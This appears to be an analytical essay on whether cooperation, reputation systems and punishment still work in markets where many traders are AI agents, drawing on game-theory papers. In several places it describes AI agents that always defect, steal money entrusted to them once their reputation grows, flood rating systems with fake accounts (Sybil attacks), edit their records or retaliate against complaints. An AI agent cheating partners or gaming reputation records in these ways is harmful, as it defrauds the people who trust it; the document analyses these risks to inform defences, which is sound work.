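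Traders would still have to notice a 3,001st defector. A trader judging only from their own random deals would need about 21 million deals before the standard error of their estimate of the share of defectors was as small as the change caused by one more defector. A platform that checked every deal could notice immediately, but it could also identify the defector, which would be far more useful than a count.

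The number of committed defectors can also be uncertain even when the number of AI agents is known. If each of the 3,000 agents had a 10% chance of being a committed defector, there would be about 300, give or take 16, and a single copycat would again be hard to detect. The number of human defectors is uncertain too. If each of the 7,000 humans had a 1% chance of being a committed defector, Δ among them would be about 4.8%, and rational humans could cooperate at most 19% of the time.

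A label that people can see before a deal would help more, because they could then avoid AI agents. But it wouldn't make people any easier to tell apart from one another, so their dealings with each other would still take place in an anonymous market of 7,000 people, where the same 19% limit applies.

Copies of one model, by contrast, may all defect or all cooperate. The number of defectors among the 3,000 agents would then be either 0 or 3,000, and a single copycat would stand out in either case. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) note in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* that their result would typically fail if some players' types were especially strongly correlated, because others could detect a deviation by comparing those players. If nine copies of a model deliver and the tenth does not, the tenth is probably not following the shared policy.

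That wouldn't preserve cooperation among the humans, though. If each human independently has a 1% chance of being a committed defector, the total number of defectors will be around 70 or around 3,070, depending on the model. In either case, one more human defector is as hard to detect as before, so the 19% limit still holds.

### Punishing defectors without hurting everyone else

In the 2023 paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky drop the assumption that traders can't single anyone out. They show that cooperation then depends on whether the others can hold a defector's earnings below the population average. If they can't, rational traders do better by copying the defectors, and cooperation in a large market collapses as before. If they can, rational traders have a reason to set themselves apart from the defectors, even if punishment never changes how the committed defectors behave.

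The prisoner's dilemma with visible partners passes this test. Traders can cooperate with each other while defecting against anyone who has defected. If 1% of traders are committed defectors, a rational trader then earns about 0.99 per round and a defector earns nothing. In the equilibrium that Sugaya and Wolitzky construct, rational traders identify themselves in the first round by doing something a committed defector never does, and the others treat them accordingly from then on. This requires traders who are patient and can see all of everyone's actions.

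Being able to reward individuals is not enough to sustain cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that when players in a large public goods game send their own money to reward contributors, a cent of every dollar is lost. Someone who neither contributes nor pays rewards therefore always earns more than the average player. Rational players copy that behaviour, and both the contributions and the rewards disappear. Fines can restore cooperation because free-riders can't opt out of them, so their earnings can fall below the average.

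If rewards come from many separate funders, and each has some chance of being committed to paying nothing, nearly all of them stop paying and the players stop contributing. A single funder with enough money can avoid this by paying everyone who contributes and nobody else. In a market, a large platform could play that role, but a crowd of small traders could not.

Targeted punishment can also fail when cooperation benefits bystanders. Suppose that helping a partner costs $1 and brings the partner $3, but also gives every other trader a benefit worth X. A defector whom everyone refuses to help still collects X each time others help one another. In this example, defectors earn more than average if X is more than $1, and cooperation fails even though everyone knows who they are. Honest sellers create such a benefit when they give a marketplace a good reputation, because cheats on the same site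 profit from it too.

### Partners who rarely meet

Recognising a partner is of little use if you will rarely meet again. In a market of 10,000 people where each makes one random deal a day, a trader meets any particular partner about once every 27 years. Few people would pass up a profitable chance to cheat for fear that one person would retaliate that much later.

*Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that cooperation fails in a large market with a few committed defectors unless traders talk to each other, even if they remember every partner. Wolitzky attributes this to a shortage of information. Each deal reveals only whether one partner cooperated, so keeping track of 10,000 traders takes on the order of 10,000 deals.

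Talking solves this because news can spread as fast as defection does under contagion. In the working paper, traders keep blacklists of defectors, share them before each deal, and defect against anyone listed. If each person who hears about a defection passes the news on, it could reach 10,000 traders in little more than the minimum of 14 rounds, or a few weeks at one deal a day. To avoid punishing those who punish defectors, traders can blacklist only people who defected against a cooperating partner.

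A blacklist does little against owners who keep changing their agents' accounts. The records must also be hard to tamper with. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, finds that when players can add or remove entries, those who stay in the market long enough almost never cooperate.

### Splitting the market into smaller groups

Traders who can't identify defectors can still limit the damage by dealing within smaller groups, which are less likely to contain one. The cost is that they give up profitable deals with everyone outside. The working paper calculates the best balance for patient traders who use contagion strategies. A group of N traders stays cooperative only if it contains no committed defector, which has probability (1 − z)^N. If each additional member adds the same amount to everyone's opportunities for trade, a trader's expected earnings are proportional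 to

N(1 − z)^N.

The expected gain from trade is largest when the group size N is about 1/z, where z is the share of committed defectors. If 1% of actors are committed defectors, the best group size is about 100. A group of that size has only a 37% chance of containing no defector, so nearly two-thirds of the groups would fail. Smaller groups would fail less often but would give up too much trade.

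Better strategies might allow somewhat larger groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky conjecture that there is an equilibrium in which each extra defector reduces cooperation by a constant factor instead of ending it. With g and l at 1, the best group size would then be about 200, and traders would earn roughly twice as much.

The share of defectors matters a lot here, unlike in the large market. If AI agents raised it from 1% to 10%, the best size under contagion would fall from about 100 to about 10, and expected earnings would fall by about 90%. The loss would be smaller for traders who need only a few partners, such as someone who buys bread every day from one honest baker, than for those who may need the whole market to find a rare spare part.

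Small groups have another advantage that this calculation leaves out. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out in *Sustaining Cooperation* that members of small groups can observe each other's behaviour accurately, which makes the threat of exclusion or punishment powerful. Partial separation might not be enough, however. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that when g is 1, their theorem still holds if some pairs of traders are up to 1.4 times as likely to meet as others. For the theorem not to apply, people would have to deal with their own circle much more often than with outsiders.

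The calculation also assumes that defectors are spread among the groups by chance. An owner with 100 copies of a dishonest AI agent could place one in each of 100 groups. Under contagion strategies, cooperation would then fail in all of them, even though only 1% of the traders were defectors. To prevent this, groups would have to check who controls each new member before letting it in.

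## Do reputation systems still work when many of those rated are AI agents?

Reputation systems show how a trader treated earlier partners. This removes the anonymity that allows a few committed defectors to end cooperation in a large market. But a reputation deters cheating only if enough future partners know it and if it reflects what the trader did. AI agents can undermine both conditions, although some kinds could help.

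### How many partners need to know?

Suppose traders play the donation game with a new partner in every round. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) describes a version in which each player sees the partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. A trader who always helps pays c and receives b, which leaves b − c per round. A trader who never helps receives b only from partners who haven't heard, or b(1 − q) on average. Helping therefore pays if

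b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, more than one partner in three has to know the trader's reputation.

AI agents that always defect raise this requirement, because reciprocators waste help on the ones they don't recognise. If reciprocators make up a share x of the market, and can refuse known defectors without harming their own reputations, they earn more than defectors when

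x > c(1 − q) / (q(b − c)).

This is the tit-for-tat threshold with q replacing w, the chance of meeting the same partner again, so it is again 50% of the market at q = 0.5 and 12.5% at q = 0.8. So in principle, a good reputation system can support honest trade even when most traders are AI agents that defect. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that refusing a defector does not harm the refuser.

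### Telling a justified refusal from a cheat

Image scoring, the simplest way to judge traders, improves a trader's reputation when she helps a partner and harms it when she refuses, whoever the partner is. A seller who turns away a buyer known for cheating loses as much reputation as one who cheats an honest buyer. A seller who cares about future customers may do better to serve the cheat, who then goes unpunished. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, explain that this happens because a partner's reputation does not affect a trader's own future earnings. Traders are therefore willing to help good partners and refuse bad ones only if helping and refusing are worth exactly the same to them.

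Under standing, refusing a bad partner doesn't hurt a trader's own reputation, which gives traders a reason to punish cheats. But to judge whether a seller's refusal was justified, observers have to know the buyer's standing. That depends on how the buyer treated earlier sellers and on those sellers' own standing, and so on. Clark and colleagues doubt that many groups could work this out without a central record-keeper.

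*Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2024) compares two of the several versions of standing to image scoring and to a harsher rule called shunning. The table shows the reputation a trader gets for each act.

| Judging rule | Helps a good partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
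| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that observers may not need the whole chain of past dealings, because a record of what both sides did in each deal can be enough. If the seller refused and the buyer also defected, the refusal was probably justified, and nobody has to look up the buyer's past. eBay users can't see how a trader's earlier partners behaved, while Airbnb users can look up the feedback their partners left about others.

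### What should a short record show?

Few buyers read a seller's whole history. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) models a very large population in which random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma, and each player sees a small random sample of the partner's past actions. A few players are committed to fixed behaviour, as some AI agents might be.

If the gain from defecting against a cooperator (g) is larger than the gain from defecting against a defector (l), constant defection is the only stable outcome, however many past acts players can see. A partner with many defections on record will probably defect again, so players have less to gain from cheating that partner than from cheating one with a good record. This result assumes that players respond only to what they see of their partner. If they can also use other information, such as their own history, Heller and Mohlin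 rule out only full cooperation.

If l is larger than g, people can keep cooperating as long as they see at least two of a partner's past acts. They help if those acts include no defections, sometimes refuse if they include one, and refuse if they include two or more. If people see only one past act, cooperation is possible only when g is at most 1.

Showing more of each deal can help or hurt cooperation. When players see what both sides did, they can sustain cooperation only if g is smaller than (l + 1)/2. Above that level, players are deterred from defecting only if future partners are more likely than not to retaliate. When retaliation is that common, a player seen defecting against a cooperator is more likely to be an ordinary player reacting to something in that partner's record than a committed defector. A player seen defecting against another defector then looks like the more dangerous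 partner, so players punish justified refusals to cooperate.

The same limit applies if the record shows only whether a deal went wrong and not whose fault it was, as in a dispute where each side blames the other and the marketplace can't tell who is right. An honest trader who deals with a cheat then gets the same mark as the cheat.

The record that works best in Heller and Mohlin's analysis shows only how a partner treated people who cooperated. Refusing to cooperate with a defector doesn't appear on this record, so players can do it without hesitation, and they can sustain cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. The table gives four examples in which players see several past deals.

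| Game | Only the partner's acts visible | Both sides' acts visible | Only acts towards cooperators visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5, l = 1 | cooperation possible | cooperation possible | cooperation possible |
| g = 1.4, l = 1.5 | cooperation possible | not possible | cooperation possible |
| g = 0.6, l = 0.5 | not possible | cooperation possible | cooperation possible |
| g = 1, l = 0.5 | not possible | not possible | cooperation possible |

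Clark and colleagues are more optimistic about records that show what both sides did. One difference is that their records summarise a trader's whole history, while Heller and Mohlin's players see only a sample of it.

Heller and Mohlin also assume that committed players are very rare, which may not be true of AI agents. Suppose the record shows only the partner's acts, and honest traders refuse a partner only if both of two sampled acts were defections. When honest traders refuse a defector, the refusal goes on their own record as a defection, so they sometimes refuse each other too. If a share a of all traders always defect, honest traders refuse a share a/(1 − a) of their partners. They refuse each other about 1% of the time with 10% defectors, and 18% of the time with 30%. Once half of all traders always defect, honest traders refuse everyone. A record that showed only acts towards cooperators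 would prevent this, because refusals of defecting AI agents would never appear on it.

### Running out of credit

A marketplace could also keep a running count of each trader's defections. In the 2020 model by Clark and colleagues, a player's count rises by one whenever the player defects, and occasionally by mistake when the player cooperates. Two players cooperate only if both counts are below a tolerance K. A player whose count reaches K has a bad record permanently. Clark and colleagues suggest that online marketplace users behave roughly like this if they deal honestly except with partners who have too many negative reviews.

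When players stay for a long time and errors are rare, this system can sustain cooperation only if

g < l/(1 + l).

Even then, the share of players with good records can't exceed l/(1 + l), which is 71% if l is 2.5. At 71%, two randomly matched players both have good records only about half the time.

The ceiling comes from players who are one defection away from a bad record. When such a player meets a partner with a bad record, who will defect, the player is supposed to defect too. Cooperating would save the player's good record but lose l. If a share μ of players have good records, a saved record is worth μ/(1 − μ) on average, because it earns 1 per meeting until the next partner with a bad record comes along. The player defects only if l is larger than this, so μ must be below l/(1 + l). If good records were more common, players would cooperate even with partners who have bad records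 in order to keep their own good ones. The share μ must also exceed g, since otherwise newcomers would gain by cheating.

These conditions are demanding. The example with g = 0.5 and l = 1 just misses them, because l/(1 + l) is also 0.5. The donation game never meets them, because g equals l. But the ceiling applies only to systems with permanent bad records. Clark and colleagues (2021) show that more elaborate records of a player's own acts can support nearly full cooperation in some games where l exceeds g. In some of these games, some players must cooperate even with partners who are about to defect, so that fewer people end up with bad records.

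AI agents that always defect damage honest traders' records, because refusing to trade with them counts as a defection. Suppose a record turns bad after K = 5 defections, the system makes no errors, and 10% of partners are known defectors. An honest trader then refuses one partner in ten, so their good record lasts 50 meetings on average. If half of all partners are known defectors, it lasts 10. These figures are upper limits, because traders must also refuse honest partners whose records have turned bad. Raising K would make good records last longer, but it would also let a trader with a clean record cheat more often before anyone reacted.

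Clark and colleagues simulate a market with K = 2, a 2% error rate and players who stay for five rounds on average. The share of good records settles at about 99% if everyone starts with a clean record, but recovers only to about 65% if everyone starts with a bad one. A wave of defecting agents might therefore leave a market with fewer good records even after the agents had gone.

These models are too pessimistic about some markets. When a seller turns down an order, the refusal often goes unrecorded because no deal took place. The problem is more serious when both sides have already committed, for example when a seller withholds a parcel because the payment looks fraudulent.

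Deals that involve more than two parties are more fragile. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a public goods game in which each player knows the reputations of the other group members. Under the most robust rules, players contribute only when all the others are in good standing. If 30% of players were in bad standing, a player in a group of three would have two good partners only 49% of the time. Wei and colleagues identify 128 of these robust combinations of judging rule and behaviour. Twelve of them have a tipping point below which good reputations are too scarce for players with bad ones to recover.

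### AI agents that reward good reputations

AI agents can also follow the reputation system themselves. Pires and Santos simulate 100 players in a donation game where the recipient gains twice what the helper gives up, and everyone shares the same opinion of each player. Humans can always help, always refuse, or discriminate by helping only partners in good standing. They copy more successful players under the Fermi rule. Without AI agents, most humans end up always refusing.

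In Pires and Santos's model, replacing about 4 or 5 of the 100 players with AI agents that help only those with good reputations sharply raises cooperation under the norms of simple standing and stern judging. Cooperation rises less under image scoring and hardly at all under shunning. When the benefit of receiving help is only 1.1 times what the helper gives up, about 15 agents are needed. The agents raise cooperation partly because helping selectively earns a higher payoff when more partners do it, and partly because humans copy them. When Pires and Santos prevented the copying, the effect was weaker but followed the same pattern.

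The agents' effect on cooperation also depends on how people view them. Discriminating agents raise cooperation even under shunning if people always regard them as good, whatever they do. If people always regard them as bad, a few agents still raise cooperation, but a large number lower it because they refuse to help one another.

Agents with fixed behaviour do much worse. Those that always help leave human cooperation largely unchanged, because people exploit them. A few agents that always defect destroy cooperation under every judging rule, even when b is high. This effect is much larger than the threshold formula suggests. Part of the difference may arise, as it did with tit-for-tat, because humans in the main version of the model can imitate the defecting agents. The results could also change in games where g and l differ, since the two are equal in the donation game.

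Public reputations depend on people agreeing about everyone. Often they don't, and disagreements spread. If Anna thinks Ben is a cheat and refuses to help him, Carla, who thinks well of Ben, will think badly of Anna. Researchers call this the punishment dilemma. Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, find that it reduces cooperation among 100 humans to almost nothing under every rule except image scoring, where cooperation falls below 65% when b is three times c. Gossip could bring opinions back into agreement, which *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) explores among language-model agents.

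Pires and Santos then add an AI agent that people meet in a share τ of their interactions. The agent helps good partners and refuses bad ones, and humans can't copy it. Humans judge it only by whether it helped, even if they would excuse a human for refusing a bad partner. This assumption comes from research that found people judge other people by their intentions and machines by what they do.

A low τ is enough to raise cooperation between humans under image scoring and simple standing. Under stern judging and shunning, cooperation changes little until τ is higher, then rises sharply until almost everyone cooperates. Agents that always help reduce cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, and agents that always defect harm it in most cases.

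The discriminating agent works by making the reputations of defectors and cooperators more distinct. It learns about people by dealing with them directly, and it deals with far more of them than any one human does. Once it punishes defectors often enough, most humans no longer need to discriminate and help everyone. This is risky because they would be easy to exploit if the agent's owner withdrew it or changed its behaviour.

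The result also relies on a single agent, or many agents with identical opinions. Agents from competing companies might disagree about people, as humans do. Pires (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, notes that real arrangements range from one agent per person to a single agent that everybody uses. He is developing user studies to find out which rules people use to judge AI agents.

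### Language models as judges

AI systems can influence reputations without trading. A buyer may ask a chatbot whether a seller is trustworthy, or an AI agent may read the reviews and choose a partner. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 21 language models make such judgements. Each of its 43,200 prompts described one person helping or refusing to help another, and asked whether the first person was good or bad. The prompts included the model's earlier opinion of the second person and varied the names and the kind of help.

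Nearly all the models rated helping a good person as good and refusing to help one as bad. Most also rated helping a bad person as good, but they differed on refusing to help one. Some rated it as bad, as in image scoring, and others did not, as in simple standing. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

Pires and colleagues then simulated populations in which everyone judged others by one of these rules. With public reputations and b at five times c, people cooperated about 96% of the time under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. GPT-4o's judgments were close to simple standing, but it sometimes approved of people who refused to help a good person, and this small lapse led to low cooperation.

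The ranking changed when each person kept a private opinion of everyone else. Llama 3.3 70B's rule then produced almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which was close to image scoring, still produced a moderate amount. A marketplace with a central record might therefore need a different model to judge reputations than a group of friends who each ask a separate chatbot.

Telling models to maximise cooperation moved the judgements of every model tested with that prompt towards image scoring. This should help when reputations are private, but would be worse than simple standing when they are public. Almost all the models also judged people differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, so an honest seller could get a worse reputation because of their name. The context of the help affected judgements even more.

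These models are now several generations old, so their rules may no longer be typical. The group experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that judging is still difficult for language models. With more information about the other players, the models became more inclined to punish, but they didn't consistently follow the rule of helping only when everyone is good.

### Cheap names

Even if every rating is accurate, a reputation system can't punish a cheat who returns under a new name. Economists use the term "cheap pseudonyms" for names that people can easily replace. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses a large market where traders play a prisoner's dilemma with g and l both equal to 1. Each round, a share α of traders leaves and newcomers replace them. If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because a trader who cheats loses the next partner's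 cooperation. If traders can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer with no record of cheating.

The market can still function if newcomers "pay their dues". Established traders sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it in order to become established themselves. In real markets, the dues can be lower prices for new sellers, slower delivery to new buyers, or having to send the goods first. When mistakes are rare, the chance that an established trader cheats a newcomer has to be at least

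1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

This is about one half if traders stay for a long time, and 69% if one in five leaves each round.

Dues are wasteful because most newcomers have done nothing wrong. With dues, the market loses α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would yield, where α is the share of traders who leave each round. The loss is 0.5% when 1% leave and 11% when 20% do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement can do much better in a large market with occasional mistakes or a few malicious players. Distrusting newcomers only after someone has cheated would make little difference, because in a large market someone almost always has.

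This loss could be much higher with AI agents, even honest ones. An owner might create an agent for a single purchase and delete it afterwards. If more than about 38% of traders left each round, even cheating newcomers every time wouldn't stop traders from changing names. Owners could avoid this by keeping one name for all their agents, but only if buyers could check that the agents belonged to the same owner.

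Copying also makes dishonesty easier. The owner of an AI agent can move the same software, with all its skills, to a new account, while a person who starts again under a new name has to rebuild by hand. The owner can also build up the reputations of many accounts at once and cheat with all of them later. Some websites discourage new names with a long registration process, but that is far less of a burden for an AI agent than for a person. A fee is harder to avoid because the owner has to pay it for each extra account.

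A good reputation can give an agent more reason to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that attracts more business as its reputation grows, and so has more to steal. Suppose customers entrust an agent with $1,000 a week, and each week it can either take its 5% fee of $50 or steal half the money, $500. If it stole and then earned nothing until it had rebuilt its reputation, honesty would earn more only if rebuilding took more than nine weeks, leaving aside the cost of good service and any cost of starting again.

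A fixed re-entry fee is less of a deterrent to successful agents. In the same example, an agent handling $200 a week would gain only $90 more by cheating than by a week of honest work, so a $100 fee would deter it. At $1,000 a week, the extra gain is $450 and the fee isn't enough. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may also keep out poor but honest traders.

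They propose an alternative called once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary gives each person a single pseudonym for a particular marketplace, using encryption so that it never learns which pseudonym belongs to whom. Traders keep their privacy but can't start again under a new pseudonym. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to owners, since an owner could otherwise get a new pseudonym by creating another agent. Schemes for agent identity face the same problem.

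### Fake and edited records

An owner with many accounts can also have them praise each other. Computer scientists call the use of many fake identities a Sybil attack. Such attacks are already a practical concern in markets where AI agents buy services from one another. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering and rating AI agents, has been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, and anyone can register. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that the standard's ratings are easy to distort. With a cut-off of 90 for trusting an agent, one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above the cut-off on every blockchain measured.

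Counting payments instead of reviews doesn't solve the problem. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 66 million agent transactions worth $6.1 million, about nine cents each. At such prices, an agent's owner can cheaply create a long trading history by having their own accounts pay each other. Ramji and colleagues, who work at the payments company Circle, propose rating a seller by the chains of past payments that connect it to sellers the buyer already trusts. Fake accounts then help only if they can attract payments from real customers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost about 20% of those buyers' total spending. That was 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method based on similarities between buyers. The approach offers less to new buyers, who have no trusted sellers to start from.

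In Pei's model, even small edits to a record can badly damage cooperation. Taking a new name erases a whole record, but Pei also lets players remove single entries or add false ones. If traders can erase entries, they can delete the new one after any deal and be no worse off than before, so their prospects never decline. Threats therefore don't work, and traders cooperate only if each good deed noticeably improves their prospects. Prospects can't improve forever, so traders have a reason to cooperate only a limited number of times, which is a negligible share of a long enough career.

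False entries cause the opposite problem. A trader who can add them can immediately fake the record it would otherwise earn later, so prospects never improve over time. Traders then cooperate only to avoid a worse record. But if the record is sometimes wrong, honest traders' prospects also decline, and those prospects can't decline forever.

Traders who stay for an intermediate time can still sustain some cooperation if records are accurate enough, depending on the game and on how traders can tamper with their records. When l is larger than g, some cooperation is possible if traders can only add entries. If they can only erase entries, Pei finds that they always defect in every equilibrium that survives small private differences in payoffs. When g is larger than l, the reverse is true. This qualifies the results of Heller and Mohlin and of Clark and colleagues, who find that a large l makes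 cooperation easier. In the games where their records work best, owners who delete bad reviews are a greater threat to a marketplace than owners who invent good ones.

An AI agent doesn't retire, so it could trade under one name for far longer than a person. Normally that would give it more reason to protect its reputation. But if its owner can edit the record, a longer career brings it closer to the case in which cooperation almost disappears.

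## Does punishment work on an agent that feels nothing?

A cheated trader can pay to make the cheat lose money now, rather than wait for a bad record to deter the cheat's future customers. This kind of punishment is powerful among people, and anger seems to drive much of it. An AI agent feels no anger or guilt, but punishment can still cost it or its owner money.

### Punishment among people

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000), 112 students in Zurich played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common project. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained 0.6. The students played ten rounds of this game and ten of a version with a second stage, in which they saw what each of the others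 had contributed and could give them punishment points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. Giving someone one point cost the punisher 1 token, and giving ten cost 30.

If three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free-rider earns 44 tokens and the others earn 24 each. If the other three each spend one token on punishment, the free-rider keeps 30.8, slightly less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing. But someone who cares only about money won't spend that token unless it improves their own later earnings. If all players are known to be rational and selfish, standard theory predicts that nobody contributes, with or without the option to punish, and that nobody punishes.

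Fehr and Gächter kept some groups together for all ten rounds and reshuffled the others after every round. The table shows the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

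In the fixed groups, 82.5% of players contributed all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment. In the last round without it, 53% of the same people contributed nothing.

Players could not build a reputation, because the screen listed the others' contributions in a random order and did not show who had punished whom. Groups that started without punishment contributed more as soon as it became possible, before anyone had used it. In the fixed groups, players who still contributed less than the full amount and were punished for it gave more in the next round 89% of the time.

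In the first round, groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. By the last round, fixed groups earned about 20% more with punishment and reshuffled groups about 10% more, because contributions had risen or held steady with punishment and collapsed without it.

In their 1999 working paper of the same title, Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people who had not played the game how angry they would feel if they met a free-rider who had contributed 2 francs. When the others had contributed 14 to 18 francs, the median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the others had contributed only 3 to 7 francs, it was 4. People who imagined being the free-rider in the more generous group expected the others' anger to be higher, with a median of 7. Fehr and Gächter argue that anger makes the threat of punishment believable, because angry people punish even when they lose money by doing so. Their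 evidence is indirect, since these 33 people did not punish anyone. But the ratings match behaviour in the game, where players punished free-riders more heavily the further their contributions fell below the others' average.

Punishment can also make contributing less attractive. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found that in some cities people punish those who contribute. Some of this may be revenge by free-riders who blame the contributors for earlier punishments.

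Hopfensitz and Reuben, in *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment*, found that anger also leads punished people to retaliate, which makes a norm more expensive to enforce. In their experiment, punishment was an effective deterrent only when the people punished also felt guilt, which weakened their desire to retaliate. This mattered less in Zurich, where punished players did not know who had punished them. An AI agent has neither the anger that causes retaliation nor the guilt that restrains it. It would retaliate only if its programming or training led it to, for example because its owner wanted to deter complaints.

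### What punishing costs

Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson (2003) explain how punishers can survive among people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others. Punishers lose little when defectors are rare. If a punisher loses k for each defector they meet, and defectors make up a share a of the market, the punisher earns ka less per meeting than a cooperator who never punishes. If defectors respond to fines by cooperating, a falls towards zero and so does this loss. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, describe an experiment in which people could choose between groups with and without punishment. Everyone came to prefer the groups with punishment, and eventually the threat alone was enough to keep everyone contributing.

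If AI agents kept defecting however often people fined them, the cost of punishing would not fall. The table shows this cost for k = 0.5, in a game where mutual cooperation pays 1. The last column gives the chance that a punisher copies a cooperator who never punishes, using the earlier Fermi rule with β = 10. If both earned the same, that chance would be 50%.

| Share of defectors that never respond | Cost to a punisher per meeting | Chance of copying a non-punisher |
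|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 51% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 62% |
| 30% | 0.15 | 82% |

At 1%, a slightly better reputation could easily make up for what punishers lose by punishing, but at 30%, punishers would soon become rare unless they received a substantial reward.

Having fewer punishers would also weaken the deterrent for people who do respond to fines. Suppose a punisher pays 0.5 to take 1.5 from the target. With g = 0.5, a person who meets mostly cooperators gains 0.5 by cheating but loses 1.5 whenever the partner is a punisher. Cheating then leaves that person worse off on average only if more than a third of partners punish. If the cost of fining AI agents pushed the share of punishers below a third, selfish people would start cheating too.

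Traders who can recognise AI agents could avoid this by punishing only people. The cost would then fall back to k times the share of human defectors. The agents would keep cheating without being fined, but people could still refuse to deal with them.

### Leaving it to others

Even when punishing takes few resources, an agent can use fewer by leaving it to others, which researchers call second-order free-riding. One remedy is to punish those who fail to punish, but Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out that somebody must then enforce that rule too, and so on without end. Another is for everyone to pay into a common fund for fines in advance, which reveals who hasn't paid even before anyone cheats.

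The problem is worst when punishers are rare, because a lone punisher bears the whole burden. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) argues that people in real communities avoid this by gossiping, finding out who else is willing to punish, and acting only when enough others will join in.

The model has groups of 18 that stay together for 25 rounds on average. Cooperating costs a member c and produces a benefit of 2c or more, which the whole group shares equally. In the first round, punishers incur a cost to signal that they are willing to punish, and they punish only if enough others have signalled too. The cost to each punisher also falls as more members punish, because a heavily outnumbered target is unlikely to retaliate. In the main example, punishing one target costs a lone punisher 1.5c, while five punishers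 bear a cost of 0.06c each, or 0.3c in total.

When cooperation yields a benefit of twice its cost and group members are unrelated, punishers die out if they are willing to act with fewer than three others. If they insist on more support, punishers and non-punishers can coexist stably, but only if punishers are already fairly common. Boyd and colleagues find that punishers can spread from very low numbers if group members are somewhat related, as in hunter-gatherer bands. Strangers who trade online are unrelated, so punishment among them would need another way to get started.

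Learning might help punishment work. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had successive groups of ten students play a public goods game in which punishment worked better when more people joined in. In one experiment, each group left written advice, which the researchers read aloud to the next group. Later groups became better at coordinating punishment.

The model by Boyd and colleagues assumes that non-punishers start cooperating once the group has punished them. Suppose instead that three of the 18 members are AI agents that always defect, and that the other 15 cooperate, including five punishers. Each cooperator gains about 0.67c per round from the group's cooperation, after subtracting the cost of their own. Punishing all three agents every round would cost each of the five punishers 0.18c, about a quarter of this gain. It would cost a lone punisher 4.5c,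 far more than the gain from cooperation.

Coordination therefore makes punishing stubborn agents affordable, but punishing them is still not worthwhile if nobody changes their behaviour as a result. The saving also depends on the punishers outnumbering the target, and an owner with hundreds of agents in the same market could outnumber the people trying to punish one of them.

### Who responds to the loss?

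Punishment can change what the offender stands to gain, express the victim's anger, and show bystanders that the norm still holds.

Punishment can work on an agent that feels nothing because it changes the agent's incentives. Dasgupta and Musolesi demonstrate this with software agents that learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward (reinforcement learning). Cooperation increased when the agents could punish their partners, and increased further when they could also choose partners and see reputations. Punishment by third parties led to more cooperation than punishment by partners. Combining the two produced the most cooperation and produced it fastest, but the agents earned more in total when only partners could punish.

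Those agents bore the fines themselves and kept learning, but a deployed AI agent may do neither. If its underlying model no longer learns after training, a fine may not change how the agent behaves. In that case, the fine has to work through someone who can replace the agent, retrain it or give it new instructions.

Punishment may still work through the agent's owner. An owner who pays the fines and compares results has the same reason to stop the cheating as a selfish human trader would. With the payoffs above, an agent that defected against cooperators would earn 1.5 per deal but lose all of it if every partner punished it, while an honest agent would earn 1. Even an owner who didn't know why the agent was losing money might switch it off.

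But owners may not notice that an agent is doing badly, as in Anthropic's market. An owner with thousands of small transactions could overlook a few fines or treat them as a normal cost of business. Fines also don't work if nobody can find the owner or collect the money. Deposits and liability rules are meant to solve that problem.

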